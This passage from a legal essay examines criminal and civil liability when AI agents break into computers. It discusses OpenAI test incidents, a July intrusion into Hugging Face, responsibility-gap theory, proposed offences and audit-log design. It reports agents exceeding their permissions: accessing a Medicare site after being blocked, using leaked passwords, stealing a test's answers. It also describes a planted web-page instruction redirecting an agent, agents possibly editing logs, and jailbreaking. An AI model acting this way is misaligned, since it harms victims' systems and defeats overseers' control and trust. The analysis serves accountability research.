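Incidents that look alike can involve different faults. A post of 4 August by OpenAI (2026) describes two sets of tests that outside organisations ran on its models. In one, the security firm Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one. A human tester in that position could plead a mistake of fact. Irregular's staff could say that they did not know the test was connected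 to the internet.

In the other, the UK government's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose to make the test realistic, but had not told the AI agents how they could use it. That made misuse of outside services easier to foresee. But the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

An incident in Australia is closer to the shop owner's case. *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* (Patrick, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI researchers asked an AI agent to research public medical spending online. When the agent was blocked, it gained unauthorised access to a government Medicare site. If the researchers had no warning, this is version A with a different victim, and they lacked the intention required for the offence of unauthorised access.

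These disclosures will make it harder for any laboratory to call the next intrusion unforeseeable. Both sides can use them in a case about the July intrusion. OpenAI can argue that it did not fall far below the standards of its industry, since its competitors had the same problem. The prosecutor can answer that a whole industry may be taking an unjustifiable risk. Incidents that came to light after 13 July, including any of the 80 losses of control, do not show what OpenAI's staff foresaw before then.

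### Federal priorities

On 2 June, five weeks before the intrusion, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It lists the federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

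An executive order can set priorities for prosecutors but cannot change the elements of an offence, so the word "illegally" still requires intentional access. A shop owner who ordered the break-in would be an obvious target of section 4, but OpenAI would be one only if someone there intended or knowingly continued the intrusion. The order also expressly withholds authority for compulsory licensing of new models, so it contains no licence conditions against which a jury could judge OpenAI's precautions.

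In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should use its resources to pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it would be wrong to punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed. OpenAI's case fits neither description, because nobody appears to have intended a crime and no outsider tampered with the models. Patel was talking about the use of resources, so his answer does not rule out charging a careless developer, though it makes a charge less likely. The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law.

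### Investigations and lawsuits

When the Associated Press published its story on 24 September, the FBI had not announced any investigation. News coverage up to early December mentions no criminal charges against OpenAI or its staff. Hugging Face's head said on 31 July that it should be possible to take legal action against companies whose AI systems carry out such intrusions, according to Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026).

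Politicians and state officials moved faster than federal prosecutors. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August, according to CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry with a letter dated 9 September. He called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

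A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission inquiry. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also served a subpoena, according to Baker's 2 November report, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

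The lawsuits avoid the problem of intention. On 29 September a public interest law group sued in California, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In criminal law, this principle would convict people who had no guilty mind, but civil law often makes a business pay for harm it did not intend. The group wants a court order to prevent further hacking. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

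California followed with its own suit on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about the safety of its testing, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state can pursue both claims without proving that anybody meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. It is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

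## Whether there is a responsibility gap and which laws would close it

California can sue OpenAI over the July intrusion without showing that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face. A prosecutor charging unauthorised access would have to show that someone did, and would probably fail. Many writers on AI and law would call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

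### Matthias's argument

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for something only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or can predict what it will do.
3. It is therefore unjust to blame anybody for what such a machine does.

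He adds that society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so the problem will grow.

He illustrates the opening premise with a candle. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users learn what a product will do from its instructions, written or unwritten, and so control passes from the maker to them.

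Matthias supports the premise about learning machines by describing how programmers lost control in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can find and correct any mistake in it. Someone who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned and can only test it. Some machines keep learning by trial and error while people use them, so mistakes are unavoidable. Software that moves around the internet can do harm long before its maker hears of it. In one of his examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a small child as it runs around the flat. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not expect it.

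This premise is true of the details but often false of the general kind of harm. The manufacturer could not have predicted the gallop, but could have predicted that a heavy robot experimenting with new ways to move might knock a child over. Similarly, Marjorie Knoller did not have to foresee which neighbour her dog would kill. Matthias rejects a similar reply about self-learning lifts, saying that knowing 97% of them work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But whether a person can be blamed for taking a bad risk does not depend on such a guarantee. He also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, and this concession allows much of the law of negligence to apply.

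Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but they are separate in law, since a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. His argument is therefore most convincing about blame, and about cases where nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm or where the risk was reasonable to take.

### Culpability, proof and offences

People use "gap" for three situations that need different remedies. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In a proof gap, somebody is to blame but the prosecutor cannot prove it. In an offence gap, somebody is to blame but no offence covers what they did.

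Versions A and D of the shop owner's case are culpability gaps, because nobody had any particular reason to expect a break-in. Nobody is culpable in version E either, but that is because of the owner's delusion, not the AI agent. The owner would have had the same delusion, and the same answer to the charge, if they had logged in to the server personally.

Version C has a proof gap if the police never find the stranger who planted the instruction. Version B, on its most natural reading, has an offence gap. The owner was reckless, because they thought the AI agent might break in again and carried on, but recklessness is not enough for unauthorised access. A deployer that ignored thirty reports of break-ins would be in the same position.

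One case can involve more than one gap. Suppose someone at OpenAI understood the danger when the company restarted its tests on 7 July. A new offence of recklessly causing unauthorised access would cover that person, but a prosecutor would still have to find out who they were and what they knew.

Krook makes the gap look larger than it is. He considers four parties in each of five scenarios, finds the party not liable in nine of the twenty combinations, and concludes that there is a clear need for reform. In five of those nine, the party is the AI agent itself. A gap exists only if nobody in the scenario is liable, so there is no gap when the user is innocent but the developer is guilty.

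### Delegation, accidents and shared blame

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people may lack control and knowledge at the moment a machine does harm, but holds that someone is still responsible. When people delegate a task, they set it going, let somebody or something take their place, and authorise the substitute to act. Porter argues that the consequences are then attributable to them as if they had acted personally. The people who delegate include the user, the developers who designed the system and the regulators who approved it.

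"Attributable" means that others may fairly judge these people's conduct. Porter treats blame as a further question. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify the risk. In one of her examples, a lifting robot in a care home wrenches an elderly resident's shoulders and wrists. He had expressed his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower was running outside, and the combination confused the robot. The injury is attributable to the manager who used the robot and to the people who developed it. They may not be to blame, because sparing staff heavy work and helping residents to stand are good reasons to use one.

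On this account the owner in version A cannot dismiss the break-in as the AI agent's business. The owner ought to tell the competitor, delete the price list and restrict the agent's permissions. But the owner had an ordinary commercial purpose and no sign of danger, so it is hard to find anything to blame the owner for. Porter has usefully shown who must answer for the harm, but the culpability gap remains. Her rule would also be much too broad for criminal law, since it would treat an employer as having personally committed a human assistant's unexpected break-in.

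Another reply to Matthias is that some harms are just accidents. He accepts this himself for a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. If a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay make it fall into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He sees a gap only when the vehicle steers itself using what it has learned. If everyone took proper care in both cases, it is hard to see why only the second is a threat to morality rather than bad luck. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that a responsibility gap, where there is one, is not necessarily a problem.

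German criminal lawyers have a doctrine called permissible risk, under which society tolerates the dangers of some useful activities, such as driving, as long as people take the required care. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) examines whether the doctrine can cover AI systems, which would leave nobody liable for some of the harm those systems cause. If it can, a culpability gap sometimes results from society's decision that the benefits are worth the risk.

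Several people can also be at fault for the same act by an AI agent. A user may have granted too many permissions, a deployer may have ignored complaints and a developer may have rushed its tests. None of them is excused because the others were also at fault. But carelessness by several people does not add up to the intent required for a crime such as an intentional break-in.

### Retribution and deterrence

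In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher doubts that the public will accept "it was an accident" as an explanation, because people who suffer harm often want to see someone punished. As machines cause more of that harm, he argues, there will increasingly be no one who deserves punishment, since robots cannot deserve it and the people who make or use them often will not. Courts might then punish scapegoats, or the public might lose faith in the law.

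People's desire to punish probably depends partly on how a harm looks. A vehicle in a hole on Mars looks like bad luck, but an intruder who uses a leaked password at 3 a.m. looks like a criminal. Danaher gives a good reason to expect pressure for convictions, but not a reason to convict anyone who is blameless. A competitor who gets an explanation, an apology and compensation may also want less revenge.

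Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, move the discussion from what people deserve to how to prevent the harm. Their main example is an AI trader whose owners tell it to maximise profits. It learns that the most profitable method is to manipulate the market by placing orders it intends to cancel. For this to be a "hard AI crime", four things must be true:

- The AI agent chose its own means to the goal.
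- No human took part in its decisions.
- Nobody behind it intended the crime or could reasonably have foreseen it.
- The AI agent pursued whatever further aim the offence requires, such as personal gain.

They contrast this with the case of Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain who helped set off the 2010 "flash crash" in the American stock market. His trading program carried out his own strategy, so investigators could trace the manipulation to his choices and there was no responsibility gap.

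Nerantzi and Sartor think that asking whom to blame for a hard AI crime leaves legislatures with a bad choice between weakening the rule that only culpable people deserve punishment and relying on civil and administrative penalties that may be too weak to prevent the conduct. They propose a separate system of sanctions aimed at AI agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected payoff. Such an agent would count a sanction as a reduction in its payoff. Critics of using criminal law purely for deterrence object that people are not so rational, and that it is wrong to use a person to frighten others. Neither objection applies to a machine that is designed to calculate payoffs and has no moral rights.

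The proposal usefully separates preventing a harm from punishing someone for it. But somebody has to build the sanction into the AI agent's calculations, and a developer able to do that could usually forbid market manipulation directly. According to a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, the only proper candidates for punishment are humans who fail to give their AI agents a mechanism for complying with the law, or who delegate to them carelessly.

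Hard AI crimes may also be rare. In a later chapter, *Crimes without criminals* (2025), Nerantzi and Sartor describe them as harmful acts that no human planned "or was even able to foresee". Version A could qualify, but version B could not, because the owner had seen the AI agent do the same thing before.

### Strict liability and bypassing safeguards

In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper that treats liability gaps as a serious concern. The Commission says causation and mental states are difficult to establish when an AI system acts autonomously and nobody can see how it reached its output. It raises legal personality for AI systems as a radical possibility but proposes no reforms.

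Krook would hold users strictly liable for risks of AI agents that are common knowledge, and would hold the taskers whom AI agents hire to the same standard. If it became well known that AI agents insert security flaws into software, a user whose agent did this could be guilty regardless of their state of mind. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under Britain's Animals Act 1971, although that Act makes keepers liable for compensation rather than guilty of a crime.

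Strict liability would close the offence gap in version B and narrow proof gaps about what the owner knew, but it could also convict the owner in version A. After months of news about Hugging Face, a prosecutor could say that everybody knows AI agents break into computers. A shopkeeper who does not follow technology news would then be guilty of ignoring a danger even though they had never heard of it. If the court would acquit because a reasonable shopkeeper might not have known, the offence is one of negligence, and the statute should define it that way. Taskers would be in an even worse position, because someone an AI agent pays to deliver a Pepsi has no practical way to find out what else the agent is planning.

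Krook suggests holding developers strictly liable for "systemic risks", meaning harm on a scale that affects whole societies or their infrastructure. He has in mind the offences that apply to chemical companies when poisons reach rivers. Strict liability is easier to justify when the penalty is a fine for a company rather than prison for a shopkeeper. But Krook acknowledges that, after more than twenty years of research, people can still get around models' safety rules, so even a very careful developer could be convicted.

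He also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, often called jailbreaking. A user might do this by asking a model to play a robber in a story, so that it gives advice it would otherwise refuse. The offence would help most with proof, because a prosecutor might be able to show that a user had disabled the rules against hacking, even without evidence of which computer the user wanted to enter. It would not cover version A or B, because the owner bypassed no safeguards in either.

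People who jailbreak for a good reason risk unfair punishment. Krook mentions researchers, who need to find weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI's own July test would be an example. Legislators could protect researchers by requiring an intention to commit or help a further crime, but this would bring back much of the difficulty of proving intention.

### Endangerment

An endangerment offence punishes people for creating a danger, whether or not anyone is harmed. Singapore has gone furthest in drafting one for software in general. In 2018, a committee reviewing its penal code set out two possible offences, each punishable by up to one year in prison, a fine of up to 5,000 Singapore dollars, or both.

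One offence would apply to people who make, alter or use a computer program and rashly, negligently or knowingly put human life or safety at risk. It would not cover the shop owner, because copying a price list does not endanger anyone. The other would apply to anyone who has care of a program that is likely to cause injury, or "danger or annoyance to the public", and who knowingly fails to take reasonable steps to prevent this.

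The second draft could close the offence gap in version B if a break-in counts as a danger or annoyance to the public. But "knowingly" may refer only to the failure to take steps, so an owner who knows that they have not read the AI agent's log could be guilty without knowing that the agent was dangerous. "Likely" is also a poor fit, because a break-in that is unlikely in any one task can still happen often across all of a developer's customers.

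The Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law returned to these drafts in its 2021 report on robotics and AI. It rejected legal personhood for AI systems and noted that the drafts left unclear what steps a person would have to take. It also considered copying workplace safety law, under which an employer must take whatever measures are reasonably practicable to avoid harm. The duty would fall on whoever was closest to the system and had the resources to change what it did.

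This is the most promising of Singapore's ideas for AI agents, because a small shop can rarely test or modify the agent it uses. The deployer that has received thirty reports of break-ins can block leaked passwords for every customer at once. The main danger is that courts will judge with hindsight what was practicable, and punish a company for missing a precaution nobody had thought of at the time.

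Kızılırmak considers a related offence of placing dangerous products on the market, which would focus on the decision to launch. If managers released an AI agent after reading that it used stolen passwords in 2% of difficult tasks, a court could judge that decision without waiting for a particular break-in. The managers would be at fault if they knew the risk was unreasonable, but the legislature would have to define how much risk makes a general-purpose product dangerous.

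### Companies that fail to prevent harm

In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple. Existing rules on company crime are of limited use when no human in the company has committed a crime.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a way around this. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The proposal is modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. In Slabe's version, nobody else needs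 to have committed a crime.

Deployment would include a company's internal use of a system, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. A trial over the Hugging Face intrusion would then be about containment, monitoring and the decision to restart, which are what people disagree about. Slabe's offence would also be easier to prove, because the prosecutor would not have to find out which employee knew what.

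The company most at risk of unfair conviction is one that was careful but cannot prove it. Slabe describes the proposal as in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant has to disprove negligence. A jury would have to convict if it thought the company was 51% likely to have been careless, or if it could not tell either way. This is easier to accept for a company, which holds the evidence and cannot go to prison, than for a shop owner. The wording also fails to cover a company that runs somebody else's model as a service for small shops. Such a company has deployed the system but not developed it, so it would escape liability even after thirty reports. Changing the wording to "developed or deployed" would cover it, though legislators would then need to exclude small businesses that merely use the service.

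The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts could infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that this ignores how good the company's safeguards were, and that a pattern may be hard to prove. He cites an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 AI agents took part in the July attack. A court would have to decide whether that was a pattern or a single incident. It is also doubtful that OpenAI benefited, since agents that steal a test's answers make its results worthless.

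Krook prefers an Australian idea called "systems intentionality", which is that a company's state of mind lies in its policies and ways of working. Australia's High Court drew on this approach in *Productivity Partners* (2024), a civil case about a training college that had removed checks on the students it enrolled. Krook would consider a developer reckless if it had a poor safety culture and inadequate testing.

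Treating every bad system as reckless would make fault easier to prove where knowledge is scattered across teams. However, a bad system can result from inattention as easily as from a decision to accept a risk, so this rule would sometimes punish negligence as if it were recklessness, which is more serious. It would also require a new offence for which recklessness is enough, since it is not enough for unauthorised access.

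### Self-driving cars

Legislatures have made the most specific changes for automated driving. Another of Porter's examples shows the differences most clearly. A self-driving car is going down a street where trees cast striped shadows when a small child runs into the road. Because of the shadows, the car detects the child late. It then signals its owner, Jacinta, to take over, but she has too few seconds to respond and the car hits the child.

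In France, a 2021 ordinance removes the driver's usual criminal liability for traffic offences while an automated system is driving the car within its conditions of use. The driver must be ready to take over when the system signals, and becomes liable again once a transition period ends. The manufacturer can be guilty of unintentionally causing death or injury while the system was in control, but only if the manufacturer was at fault. Jacinta would have a good defence, and a prosecutor would have to examine how the manufacturer had designed and tested the car for such shadows.

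Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge is immune from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives itself, until the vehicle has issued a proper demand to take over and the transition period has run out. The Act controls the company behind the system mainly through regulation, under which the company can be fined or lose its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information it should disclose, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to a death or serious injury.

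So Jacinta would probably be immune in Britain too. If the company had been honest with the regulator, it might not have committed any of the Act's offences either. In such a case, Parliament has chosen to leave a culpability gap open and deal with the risk through licensing, investigation and insurance.

The Singapore committee's 2021 report also uses the term "user-in-charge", but more broadly and for all kinds of AI. It can mean the person who controls a system, approves its actions, oversees it or has a duty to step in. The report leaves more to the courts, or to later industry-specific rules, which might specify when a driver must take control. Jacinta could be in charge in this sense and still not be negligent, because a reasonable person could not have reacted in time.

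The French and British rules mainly help identify who was in charge at a given moment, and they protect people like Jacinta from being blamed for a machine they could not control. Someone without real fault could still be punished if the transition period is too short for a person who has stopped watching the road to take back control. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose 2022 report led to the British Act, said they were not in a position to specify how long the period should be.

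A similar immunity could work for AI agents in narrow, testable jobs. A regulator might authorise an agent to file small businesses' tax returns, and users would not be criminally liable for its mistakes until it asked them for a decision. The shop owner's agent is harder to authorise because it can attempt almost any task on the internet. Its requests for approval would also have to be rare and clear.

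### California's AB 316

The California statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Defendants may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

AB 316 therefore does not create strict liability. If a company sued OpenAI for damage from an escaped AI agent, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape. The claimant would also still have to prove the rest of its case. Civil law is a sensible place for such a rule, because the usual result is that one party pays another. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch likewise recommend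 modest changes to the criminal offences that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

Whether a criminal version would be just depends on which arguments it barred the accused from making. It could fairly bar an owner who ordered the break-in from arguing that the AI agent made its own choice to carry it out. But this would change little, since a court can already reject that argument by treating the agent as a tool.

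A broader rule would be unjust. When the owner in version A says that the AI agent chose to break in by itself, the owner is explaining why they lacked the intention and knowledge the prosecution must prove. A court that refused to hear this explanation would repeat Arizona's mistake in the trial of Eric Clark, where the judge could not consider psychiatric evidence on mens rea. AB 316 avoids this problem in civil cases by expressly allowing evidence about foreseeability. A criminal statute would need a similar exception for any evidence about what the accused intended, knew or foresaw.

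## Records that show what each person knew and decided

An owner who explains what they intended, knew or foresaw will need evidence, and so will a prosecutor who disputes the explanation. With an AI agent, much of that evidence can build up automatically, because the owner gave the task in writing and software carried it out. But whether it exists at trial depends on what somebody chose to record before anyone suspected a crime.

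### From the legal questions to the records

The definition of the offence is the best guide to what to record. Unauthorised access depends on what the owner intended and knew when typing the request, so the log needs to begin with that request rather than with the agent's break-in, which may come hours later. The log also needs to cover the deployer and the developer, who may know things the owner does not.

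In the records below, a tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a web page or submitting a password, together with its result. The system prompt contains the developer's or deployer's standing instructions.

| Legal question | Records that would help to answer it | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the task? | The instruction, its time, the account that sent it, and an identifier linking the AI agent to a person | Whether somebody else was at the keyboard |
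| What did that person intend? | The full wording of the instruction and later messages, the permissions granted, answers to the AI agent's questions | What the person meant by vague words |
| What risk did they know about? | The exact text of each alert, when it appeared, whether they opened or dismissed it | Whether they understood it |
| Who could have stopped it? | Requests for approval and the replies, who was on duty, who had authority to halt the task | Whether they had enough time |
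| Did an outsider interfere? | A copy of all outside text the AI agent read, followed by its tool calls | Who wrote the text |
| Did the developer or deployer contribute? | The model version, the system prompt, the safeguards switched on or off, earlier complaints | Which employee knew about the danger |

The log should preserve the words a person saw. In version B, the owner's guilt may depend on whether last week's alert described a login with a leaked password or mentioned only "unusual activity". A jury could not tell which message the owner saw from an entry that reads "alert 4417 dismissed". It helps to know how long the alert stayed on the screen, but that doesn't prove the owner read it, because they may have been away from the screen.

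Companies also need to record who received each warning. A note naming the person at OpenAI who decided to restart the security tests on 7 July, and listing the incident reports they had read, would be some of the best evidence on whether anyone there was reckless.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns companies against relying on an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. They need to show who the reviewer was, what authority that person had, what should have made them intervene, whom they could alert, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The employee who supervised forty AI agents would appear on a chart as their supervisor, but the log of six hundred approvals in one shift would show how little supervision was possible.

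### Telling versions A, B and C apart

In all three versions, the competitor's server log would show that somebody signed in at 3 a.m. with a working password and copied a file. The entry that distinguishes the versions is in the owner's or the deployer's records.

- In version B, it is last week's alert, with its text and the time at which the owner dismissed it.
- In version C, it is the copy of the web page that the AI agent read before the login, with the planted instruction in it.
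- In version A, neither entry exists.

The owner in version A therefore needs a complete log, because if the log has gaps, a missing alert is only weak evidence that there was no alert. Good records may help innocent owners even more than they help prosecutors.

In version C, the recorder must copy the page when the AI agent reads it. Saving only the web address would not be enough, because the stranger could later delete the planted text. The copy would not identify the stranger, and a prosecutor who did find the stranger would still have to show that the planted text, and not the agent's own search, led the agent to the server.

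### Making a log hard to falsify

Courts have trusted computer records too readily before. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran British post offices, relying on shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting software. The software was faulty, and the supplier's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Such evidence is hard for a defendant to find when somebody else owns the computer.

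An AI agent under investigation may also be able to edit the evidence. After the takeover of OpenAI's shared internal software, for example, any log stored there would have been open to doubt. The recorder should therefore send entries to a separate system where the agent cannot change or delete them. It should also sit between the agent and its tools, so that it records each tool call directly instead of relying on the agent's description, which may be false.

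Chaining the entries makes later changes visible. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string. The logging program calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the new entry, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous hash, the two bars mean "joined to", and *H* is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 200 entries, the recalculated hashes for that entry and the 160 after it no longer match the recorded ones.

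Someone who controls the entire log could hide a change to an entry by recalculating all the hashes. The operator can prevent this by regularly giving the latest hash to an independent timestamping service, since a rewritten log would no longer match the hash the service holds. Chaining cannot reveal an event that was never logged or correct an entry that was false from the start.

The order of events can show what a person knew, so the clocks on different machines must agree. Suppose the deployer's server displayed the AI agent's plan at 22:04:10, and the owner's laptop recorded a click on "continue" at 22:04:06. If both clocks were right, the owner clicked before the plan appeared. If the laptop was ten seconds slow, the owner had six seconds to read the plan before clicking. In version D, investigators might need to compare the time of the instruction with readings from the owner's glucose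 monitor. Machines can synchronise with a common time source, and the log should record how far each clock had drifted.

### Linking an AI agent to a person

The competitor can see only that somebody used a leaked password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a way to show a website whom an AI agent is acting for. The method builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do.

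The limits in the delegation token could be valuable evidence. An owner who had authorised the AI agent to read only public web pages could cite that restriction as a sign that they did not want a break-in. The evidence would be weaker if the restriction was a default setting that the owner had accepted without reading.

When an AI agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs a credential that links it through that agent to the original user. Otherwise, the trail ends at the first handover. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should apply existing identity standards to AI agents, including how to authorise agents and keep audit records.

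These schemes work best for AI agents that follow the rules. The shop owner's agent used a stolen password, so the server would have treated it as the competitor's employee even if it also had a valid credential of its own. The server could require a separate credential from all automated visitors, but an agent able to pass as a human could evade that too. The deployer's record of tool calls would then be the better evidence. A token also can't prove who was at the keyboard, since an employee could have typed the request on the owner's unlocked laptop.

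### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that are part of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change them.

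These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 as the date for Annex I systems. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

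One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

Even when the duties apply, they will be of limited help in a criminal trial. Six months is short compared with the five years that American federal prosecutors usually have to bring a charge. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the article does not expressly require a copy of the user's instruction or a record of who dismissed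 an alert.

These rules would almost certainly not cover the shop owner's AI agent, because researching prices is not a high-risk purpose. The Act also excludes most research and testing before release, so it would not have required logs from the internal model that did most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

Lawmakers have been more precise about cars because they know a court will ask whether the driver or the system was in control. United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a recorder to log when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires certain automated cars to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system.

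Under the French and British rules on transition periods, a few seconds can decide whether the driver is liable, and these recorders provide the times. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a record of each request for approval and the user's reply. This record would be less conclusive, because either the driver or the automated system was driving the car, whereas a user, a deployer, a developer and a stranger's web page can all influence an AI agent at once.

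A recorder of this kind also captures little about a person's attention. It could have shown that the Uber car in Tempe was driving itself, but investigators needed streaming records to find out what Rafaela Vasquez was doing.

Unlike the AI Act, which sets a minimum storage period, German law sets a maximum. The car's data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. This is a sensible model for AI agents because it ordinarily protects privacy but keeps the evidence when something has gone wrong, though it works only if somebody notices the break-in within six months.

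### Conversations with AI systems as evidence

Prosecutors already use people's chatbot conversations to prove what they intended. Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence* describes a 19-year-old whom investigators linked to vandalism through ChatGPT messages about smashing car windscreens. ABC17 News reports on a Florida murder case in which prosecutors cited questions the accused allegedly asked ChatGPT about putting a person in a dumpster, including "How would they find out".

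Prosecutors can use an accused person's own statements as evidence if they can prove who wrote them. The software's replies are not assertions by a person, so their value as evidence depends on how reliable the software is. In England, if a machine's output depends on information from a person, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires proof that the information was accurate.

The prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, who is accused of starting the fire that became the deadly Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, shows that courts can be cautious about records of a defendant's AI use. In April 2026 Judge Anne Hwang refused to exclude all the evidence from search warrants, which included ChatGPT images of a burning city on his phone (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). A month later she barred prosecutors from showing the jury AI-generated images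 of a burning city (Associated Press, 2026). His lawyer had called them "very, very prejudicial" and said they were taken out of context.

The jurors still heard that he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures of a city in flames and had cursed at it when it objected (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City*). They could not agree on a verdict, and ten of them favoured acquittal (Ding and Weber, 2026, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*). On 20 November, a second jury convicted him of arson and of destroying property by fire (Phillips and Johnson, 2026, *Verdict reached in retrial over deadly California wildfire arson case*). The first result suggests that disturbing prompts may not persuade a jury.

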